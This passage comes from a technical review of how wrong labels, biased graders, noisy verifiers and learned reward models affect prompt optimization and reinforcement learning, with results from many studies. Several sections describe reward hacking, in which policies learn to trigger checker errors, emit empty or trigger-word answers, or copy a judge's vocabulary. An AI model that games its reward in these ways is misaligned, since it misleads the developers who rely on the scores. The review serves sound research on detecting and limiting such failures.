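The 27 results cover three tasks, three models and three rates of wrong labels, and only Qwen2's drop was below the starting point. Wrong labels usually reduced the benefit of fine-tuning without eliminating it. The models are small and old by current standards, and some results are erratic. For example, Llama-2 did better with 30% flipped labels than with correct ones, so small differences in the table mean little.

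Held-out accuracy doesn't always fall after memorization begins. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic problems that included wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, then memorized the wrong answers. They stored these as exceptions to the general rule and finished with nearly perfect accuracy on new problems.

The kind of mistake also matters. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), Havrilla and Iyer found in 2024 that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in worked solutions but few logical errors that corrupt every later step.

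### When early stopping works

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, then keeps the version that scored best on that set. It should work well if the model learns useful patterns before it memorizes wrong labels. The validation set must be separate from the training set, because accuracy on the training set keeps rising as the model memorizes its wrong labels.

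Toner and Storkey tested whether the validation labels also have to be correct. They trained networks on ten datasets with six loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces), stopping after ten epochs without improvement. On handwritten digits with evenly spread label errors and the standard loss, the results on correctly labelled test data were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
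| No early stopping | 34.2% |
| Early stopping on wrong labels | 88.4% |
| Early stopping on correct labels | 88.3% |

In 93% of all the settings, a validation set with the same errors as the training data did as well as a clean one, within the variation between runs. Clean validation labels were usually unnecessary, even where the errors were uneven and the theory offers no guarantee. On the dataset that misled the decision trees, a network's measured and true accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Toner and Storkey say their theory doesn't explain why.

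The exception is when a wrong label becomes more common than the right one for some kinds of input. As soon as that happened, using the wrong labels to decide when to stop optimizing did worse than using correct ones. A developer who can't rule this out needs some correctly labelled examples, because they can't detect the problem from the wrong labels alone.

Stopping too soon can also reduce accuracy. On a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with uneven label errors, networks trained to the end were more accurate than networks stopped early with all six loss functions, even when the validation labels were correct. The ten-epoch rule probably stopped networks while they were still improving.

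*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method for choosing when to stop training if there are too few examples to set any aside for validation. It uses changes in the model's predictions on the training set. Like ordinary early stopping, it depends on the model fitting correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order on arithmetic tasks when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch. Wrong labels then produced a stronger training signal per example, and the model memorized them first. Stopping such a run early would not avoid the wrong labels.

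### Prompts optimized with wrong answers

In prompt optimization, wrong labels can mislead the model that rewrites the prompt, but they don't change any weights. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much those labels matter. In the methods it studied, a language model criticizes an answer, works out how the prompt should change, and rewrites it. The criticism is supposed to act like a gradient, the calculation used in ordinary training to adjust each weight. If it did, wrong labels should push the prompt in the wrong direction.

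Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong or random ones. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three tasks with 30 training questions each: graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operations, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. They ran 30 optimizations for each setup that always accepted the new prompt. No comparison showed a significant drop in test accuracy when the feedback contained wrong answers.

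Those comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a small one. Leaving the answers out of the feedback did lower accuracy on Web of Lies, but not on the other tasks. Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short enough to finish. Even after 100 rounds with wrong answers, the prompts still did not reproduce them.

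Wrong labels are more dangerous when they decide which prompt to keep. On the arithmetic task, Melcer and colleagues created wrong answers by adding a random whole number from −10 to 10 to the right one. Scoring against these labels almost never counts a correct answer as right. In one setup, selecting prompts with them led to lower test accuracy than selecting with correct labels (p = 0.024), though this test was exploratory. The other tasks showed no significant effect, but five runs per setup are too few to conclude that wrong validation labels are safe.

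One of the best prompts for the Web of Lies puzzles included the false claim that they always have definite answers, and told the model never to settle for "unknown" too early. In some of these puzzles, it is impossible to tell whether a character is lying, and the correct answer is "unknown". When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's sections separately, the section with this instruction had a clear effect on accuracy.

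The false claim came from a grading mistake, not from the planted wrong answers. In that run, a second language model graded the answers without seeing the correct ones, and it wrongly treated a puzzle with an indeterminate character as having a definite solution. The rewriting model turned this mistake into a general rule. The rule helped because Claude answered "unknown" too often, and that answer is rarely correct. Prompts written with the correct answers usually gave softer advice, such as trying several approaches first, and Claude often ignored it.

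The gain was real on test puzzles with the same mix of answers, but it could become a loss on a set with more indeterminate puzzles.

### A grader that favours long answers

Suppose a grading model decides whether a chat service's answers are acceptable. It passes every good answer and fails every bad short answer, but it passes a third of the bad long ones. The starting prompt produces short answers, 80% of which are good, and a new prompt produces long answers, 76% of which are good. The grader passes 80% of the short answers and 84% of the long ones (76 + 24 / 3), so the measured pass rate rises by 4 points while the share of good answers falls by 4.

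If the measured difference has a variance of 0.1 per item, adding items has this effect:

| Items | Average measured gain, with 95% margin | Chance that the worse prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 ± 13.9 points | 71% |
| 100 | 4 ± 6.2 points | 90% |
| 600 | 4 ± 2.5 points | 99.9% |

(The chances use the normal approximation.)

With 20 items, the developer sometimes avoids the wrong choice because of random noise, but with 600 the developer almost always makes it. A typical confidence interval at 600 items also excludes the true loss.

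A held-out set doesn't reveal this loss if the same grader scores it. The new prompt gains 4 points on both the selection set and the held-out set, so the measured overstatement, which is the difference between the two gains, is zero. The held-out set corrects for luck in the choice of items, but the grader favours long answers on every set. Toner and Storkey give a similar example in which someone adds a small positive amount to the target values in both the training and validation data. A model that learns to predict overly high values then looks more accurate on both.

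The developer could detect the loss by having people who don't share the grader's preference score the same answers, or by measuring something the grader doesn't influence, such as how many customers ask the same question again. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when a learned reward model is used both to train and to evaluate another model.

### Refugee assignments that could not help

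In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built a simulation in which any reported gain had to be false. It imitates refugee resettlement in the United States, where agencies place refugees in different locations and record whether they have a job 90 days later. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and others proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done somewhere else, so the same model also estimated the benefit.

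In the simulation, half of a refugee's chance of employment depends on personal characteristics and half on the location. Some locations are better than others, but no refugee is better suited than another to a particular location. All the locations are full, so if two refugees swap places, one gains exactly what the other loses. Every assignment therefore has the same expected employment rate.

Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 new simulated refugees among 43 locations. With the type of model used in 2018, which combines many small decision trees, the reported improvement in employment was around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Testing on new refugees didn't correct the bias in the estimate, because the outcomes came from the same model that chose the locations.

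Scoring the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the same data reduced the false gain for this type of model, but much of it remained. The simulation did not test sample splitting, which trains the scoring model on entirely separate data. Bastani and colleagues instead use two mathematical examples to show that sample splitting can also fail.

Suppose a treatment's strength can be set anywhere from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises steadily up to a strength of 0.9, then falls to zero at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line that starts at zero to data on randomly chosen strengths. The line keeps rising, so full strength looks best, with a predicted benefit of 95% of the maximum, but the true benefit there is zero. A second line fitted to separate data gives the same prediction, however much data there is. Randomly chosen strengths would give half the maximum benefit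 on average, so following the model does harm as well as overstating the gain.

The other example uses a model that could represent the truth exactly. Two locations are equally good for everyone, but nearly all past refugees went to one of them. Analysts often add a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, so that its predictions vary less between datasets. Here the penalty makes the model underestimate how much a refugee's characteristics matter in the rarely used location. The model therefore overestimates how well people with poor job prospects would do there, and assigns them to it. A second model trained with the same penalty makes the same mistake. Both models predict well on past data, where such placements are rare.

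Researchers often estimate a decision's benefit with the same model that chose the decision. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to improve a decision and reported the benefit. They found that 53 used a model to estimate it. In 35 of these, the same model had also chosen the decision, and only four trained the scoring model on separate data.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. Several of the researchers behind the 2018 proposal responded with new estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used actual employment records instead of predictions, looking at refugees who had happened to go to the location the algorithm would have chosen and giving more weight to those in rarely used locations.

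| Data | Gain predicted by the model | Gain estimated from actual outcomes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 analysis | 13.2 points | 14.2 points | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Updated data | 8.4 points | 4.3 points | −7.0 to 15.7 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original result. Most of their estimates, including some that combine actual outcomes with model predictions, are statistically significant. The estimates in the table suggest a real benefit, but both intervals include zero, so these estimates alone can't rule out that there was no real gain.

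## Reinforcement learning against a learned, noisy or sparse reward

A grader that favours long answers can do more damage in reinforcement learning than when a developer uses it to choose between two prompts. A misled developer can still only pick a prompt that already exists, but reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. Training against this grader makes long answers more likely, and later answers can become longer than any the original model would have written.

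### How a reward changes the weights

Researchers call the model in training the policy. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several attempts at one task.
2. A program or another model gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The software compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
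4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a task pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has an advantage of −0.58. If the grader wrongly passes a third attempt along with the two good ones, training reinforces all three equally. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes.

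A prompt optimizer compares at most a few thousand prompts for a model whose weights stay fixed, while reinforcement learning can adjust billions of weights in small steps that build on each other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that picking the best of several outputs can only return something the model already produces, while training can make a behaviour common even if it was once too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. A grader's mistakes on such rare outputs would hardly affect a comparison of two prompts, but they can largely determine what the model learns in a long training run.

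### Reward models and a "gold" standard

To train a chat model on human preferences, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chat model to score well with the reward model. Checking whether people also prefer the higher-scoring responses would take a very large number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided collecting them by using a large reward model in place of the people.

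This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores served as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

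They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of a response / original probability)

The average is over responses from the new policy, and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If the new policy is 20 times as likely as the original to write each of its responses, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1) / n, or 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two curves:

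best-of-n gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The gain is the rise in the average gold score, measured in standard deviations of that score. α sets how fast the score rises with distance, and β sets how fast the benefit shrinks. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

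### The peak and the point where the gain is gone

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β × log d − β, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain there is β × d. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β).

With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.72 |
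| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8.0 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |
| 15.0 | 225 | −0.62 |

Between 20 and 148 nats, the policy gets worse but is still better than at the start, so the run has overtuned without doing harm. Beyond 148 nats, the policy is worse than at the start, and the optimization is harmful. On this curve, the gain always disappears at 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. On the best-of-n curve, it disappears at twice the distance. A developer who watches only the proxy score would miss both the peak and the point where the gain disappears, because Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score kept rising.

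One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top response was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy's top response was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

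Normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the rise in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's responses become unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization kept helping for longer. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

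A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments it worked like early stopping. Training converged sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty.

### Later evidence on the curve

The same rise and fall also appears outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence but only about as well as a quadratic in d, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than this exact formula.

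Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, more optimization can't produce a larger true gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which responses are best. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gains with clean labels and about 95% when random noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The tests used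 best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show that the rule holds when training changes a policy's weights.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on the verdicts of language models that judged pairs of short stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. In one case, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on existing stories is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once the policy starts writing new kinds of stories.

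One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. This is a large drop from the peak, though not necessarily from the starting model. The ratings call for some caution because the gold judge, like the judges that did well, answered immediately and may have shared their preferences. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the immediate-answer runs in 42, close to an even split.

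Raychev and colleagues also found that a weaker penalty on moving away from the starting model led to higher gold ratings, which peaked at 1,122 with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' curve if the tightly constrained runs stopped well before the curve's peak. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a well-tuned KL constraint kept training stable, but the workable amount of divergence varied with model size.

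Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, would add β × d × log k to the gain. In the example above, four stages would raise the gain at d = 12.2 from zero to 3.4. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first, which is optimistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and others in which retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

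*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a fixed reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. The paper proposes updating the reward model continually, using the policy's internal states.

### Distance and the location of errors

A policy that has moved further from its starting point doesn't always do worse on the true reward. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation for a system that has five possible answers and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. When the grader overrates rare bad answers, best-of-n first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. A restricted method that stands in for prompt changes ends at 0.60, because it can't concentrate on the rare answers. When the grader instead overrates a bad answer that is already common, the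 restricted method ends at 0.04.

A wider search is therefore riskier when the grader makes mistakes on unusual outputs, but narrowing the search does little to help when the mistakes are on common ones. Wahi reports such a case from a working system. A prompt edit that copied the judge's favoured vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

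### Checkers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs tests on the code. These checkers also make errors. They may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", or pass a faulty program because the tests are incomplete.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. If errors are otherwise random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

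J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1. If the checker reverses a fraction r of all verdicts, J is 1 − 2r, the same factor by which random label errors shrink a measured difference in accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker in Cai and colleagues' tests rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

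In theory, training should still move in the right direction as long as J is positive, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi collected the experiments that tested this by deliberately adding errors. Lv and others reversed all the rewards on some questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned a point. Plesner and others reversed rewards for whole groups of attempts or for individual ones. Rad and others compared the two kinds of error at the same J. El Mansouri and others reversed rewards independently at random, and Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers.

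| Experiment | Errors | Loss compared with error-free rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lv, mathematics | 40% of questions reversed | 3.8 points |
| Plesner, programming | up to 15% of groups reversed | at most 2 points |
| Plesner, programming | 10% of individual attempts reversed | 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Rad, programming | J = 0.3, mostly false negatives | 4.8 points |
| Rad, programming | J = 0.3, mostly false positives | 6.2 points |
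| El Mansouri, several models | random reversals | 0.2 to 30.7 points |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 10% of references wrong | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | all references wrong | 9.8 points |

These losses are relative to training with correct rewards, so they don't show that the model ended up worse than it started. In Lv's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions. The low starting score suggests that many early answers were marked wrong because of their format. A model may be able to learn a format from much noisier rewards than it can learn mathematics from.

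*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner and others) reaches the opposite conclusion from *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang). Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the kind of error. Random reversals of the reward partly cancel across many attempts, but a reference answer copied from the model's own mistakes rewards an answer the model already tends to give. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of a set of supposedly wrong labels were correct, which would make training look more tolerant of noise than it is.

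The training setup also matters. El Mansouri's runs used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, but no clipping, which is commonly used to limit how much one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. When training length is fixed, slower learning can lower the final score, and with a KL penalty, even longer training may not close the gap.

No single error rate is safe for every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the published tolerance may reflect Qwen more than reinforcement learning in general.

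If the error rates are known, developers can correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues' first method is equivalent to replacing each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) / J

This is right on average, but dividing by a small J also magnifies the noise. Their second method needs only the false-negative rate and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based checker. The second method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when given the true error rates, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

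### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Low error rates can still be dangerous if the policy can cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and others in which a checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the answer had to open with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it brought no more reward than solving the problem.

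The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at first and how much reward it gained from it, so an error rate measured before training can be misleading. A trigger that appears in one answer in a thousand barely affects the checker's initial accuracy, but training makes the trigger more common each time an answer containing it is rewarded.

The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. Zhao and others trained a policy against a language-model judge that tended to accept a solution's opening words with nothing after them. The policy ended up answering "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases. In another study, 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the judge further on the phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that it still wrongly accepted.

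A false positive that the policy can't exploit may only inflate the training score. In a programming experiment, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. But Yan and others found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than when it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Judge accuracy alone doesn't determine the result, since the reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' study were more accurate but usually trained worse policies.

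### Gains from random rewards

If a coin toss decides every reward, correct and wrong answers are rewarded equally often and J is zero, so training should not improve accuracy. But in 2025, Shao and others reported a large gain from random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

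Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the prompt format at the start of training didn't match the test format, which probably made the starting accuracy too low. An instruction-tuned version of the same model gained very little from the training. But the weak baseline doesn't explain the whole gain, because random rewards still helped the base model when the format was changed.

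A larger concern is that Qwen had probably seen the MATH-500 questions, so they were not a held-out set for it. Given the first 60% of each question, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, where memorization didn't explain the result, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

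Random rewards can't supply the ability, so the model must already have it, memorized or not. Shao and others suggest that it emerges because of clipping, which limits how much each update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a word at 0.9 never reaches the limit because its probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare words more than for common ones, and repeated random updates could strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math already often reasons by writing code, which works well on these problems.

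*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that clipping has too small an effect to act as a learning signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can gain too. It says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. A strong model may do better when its outputs are less varied, even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

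*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on random words instead of problems, with rewards decided by coin toss. An OLMo-2 model went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems when each training prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The result was very different without the instruction. The gain can't have come from memorizing training questions, since there were none. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only some random runs improved.

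A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a reward measures anything useful. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without any information from the checker.

### Training on a single example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can match training on thousands. Held-out accuracy kept improving after the model had learned to solve the training problem. The paper concludes that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that a small amount of training was enough to bring it out.

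The model attempts the single problem repeatedly, and each group of attempts that contains both successes and failures provides a comparison, so the signal is less sparse than one problem would suggest. These comparisons are reliable if the reference answer is correct. One problem offers little variety, though, so training on it can strengthen habits that help with many problems but can't teach methods the problem doesn't require.

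*Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes a method that selects the problems whose rewards vary most during training. Picking even one problem this way requires first collecting rewards on many.

*Mirage or Method?* then tested the approach on other models and tasks. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both improved substantially on logic tasks they were already fairly good at, so the effect is not limited to Qwen or to mathematics. Neither model improved much on harder logic tasks. Prompt optimization also depended on existing ability, since the new prompt elicited a format the model could already produce.

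### When the reward itself has to be learned

A single training problem can be enough when the checker is reliable, but a reward model learned from human preferences needs far more data before it is useful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, regardless of model size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

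Some methods use the model's most common answer as the reference instead of an outside reward. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study only 37% of these references were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong reference and so were still marked wrong. On a small set of problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen that contest too.

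Longer training on larger sets eventually collapsed. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. A limited number of correct labels can prevent this collapse. In one study, labeling 20% of the problems was enough if the researchers chose which ones to label, but not if they picked them at random.

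## Evidence that an optimized version is better than its starting point

A reward or selection score can rise even when performance has not improved, so a developer needs measurements that were not used in the optimization. There are several kinds, and each misses some errors that another would catch.

### Audit sets

An audit set is a held-out set used only once, to compare the starting point with the final version. Because it plays no part in selecting that version, the comparison avoids the winner's curse.

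Hu and Tang's test of small held-out sets, described earlier, covered 357 runs and also checked two estimates of the gain that need no extra items. One took the gain directly from the loop's own selection scores, and the other shrank that gain using only data the loop already had.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own selection scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
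| Selection scores after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit set of 64 items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit set of 128 items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

(Typical error in percentage points, as a root mean square. Noise in the 300 held-out items used as the reference adds a little to every figure.)

With 16 selection items, the loop overestimated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and its typical error was 15.5 points. Auditing on 64 items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 the loop uses on candidates. The remaining error is nearly as large as the average true gain, so an audit of this size can expose a false gain of 20 points but can't show whether a gain of 3 points is real.

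When the loop had 256 selection items, its own score estimate was typically more accurate than the 64-item audit, although it was still 1.8 points too high on average. An audit set much smaller than the selection set therefore replaces a small bias with a larger random error. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias, but with 16 items it still left average errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

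An audit set works only once, because reusing it after another optimizer run turns it into a selection set. It also can't correct for wrong labels, a biased grader or items that don't resemble future inputs.

### Rules for keeping a change

Stricter acceptance rules try to keep bad changes out during the search. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with four of them:

- The McNemar rule keeps the best candidate only if a one-sided McNemar test against the incumbent is significant at the 5% level. If the candidate breaks nothing, it must fix at least five items.
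- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate applies the Bayes threshold, using a pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and also requires a positive measured gain.
- PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, treats the comparison as a series of bets.

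ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes the betting test. It begins with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Score the candidate and the incumbent on the next item. If both are right or both are wrong, skip the item.
2. On a discordant item, bet half of the current wealth on the candidate. If the candidate is the one that got the item right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. Otherwise multiply it by 0.5.
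3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds no matter when the test stops, so the developer can check the result after each item and stop once the answer is clear, which saves evaluations. Checking an ordinary McNemar test after each item would raise its false-positive rate above 5%.

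PACE requires strong evidence, since a candidate that breaks nothing has to fix eight items to pass, compared with five for the McNemar rule. The classifier's rise from 14 to 17 correct out of 20 would not pass. If the new prompt fixed three mistakes and introduced none, the wealth would reach 1.5³, or about 3.4. If it fixed six and introduced three, the wealth would end at about 1.4.

The fixed bet also makes small improvements hard to accept, even with unlimited data. Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points better than the incumbent and their results differ on 10% of items, so the candidate wins 60% of those. A loss reduces the wealth by a larger factor than a win increases it, so the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63%. This candidate therefore has less than an even chance of being accepted. Betting 20% of the wealth instead of 50% would let the wealth grow, but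 it would typically take about 1,500 items to reach 20.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to a whole run, so testing twenty useless candidates could produce one false acceptance on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also fails if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same items, or reuses the items from round to round. The McNemar rule has the same limitation.

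### Many bad acceptances, but similar final results

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, mainly with school math problems. A separate model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the loop reused the same 40 items to select edits. ZayxShawn used another 120 items to measure the effect of each accepted edit. An edit counted as false if it didn't raise accuracy on those 120 items, and as harmful if it lowered accuracy.

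In the first test, the starting prompt contained a deliberately bad instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false and 10% to 33% harmful. PACE kept only the removal of the bad instruction. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of items did the same, so the betting method wasn't essential here. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three rules produced the same gain of 57 points.

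The second test had no planted improvement, and the model's answers were partly random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. PACE kept less than one per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost an average of 4.9 points over three runs, but the largest lost nothing, even though all its accepted changes counted as false. Many false changes therefore made no measurable difference. Some may have been small improvements, since a test with 120 items can't reliably detect a gain of a point or two.

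Hu and Tang measured single decisions, each on 16 fresh items, and whole runs that reused 16 items for 20 rounds.

| Rule | Average effect of one decision | Held-out gain over a whole run | Changes accepted in 32 runs | Harmful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
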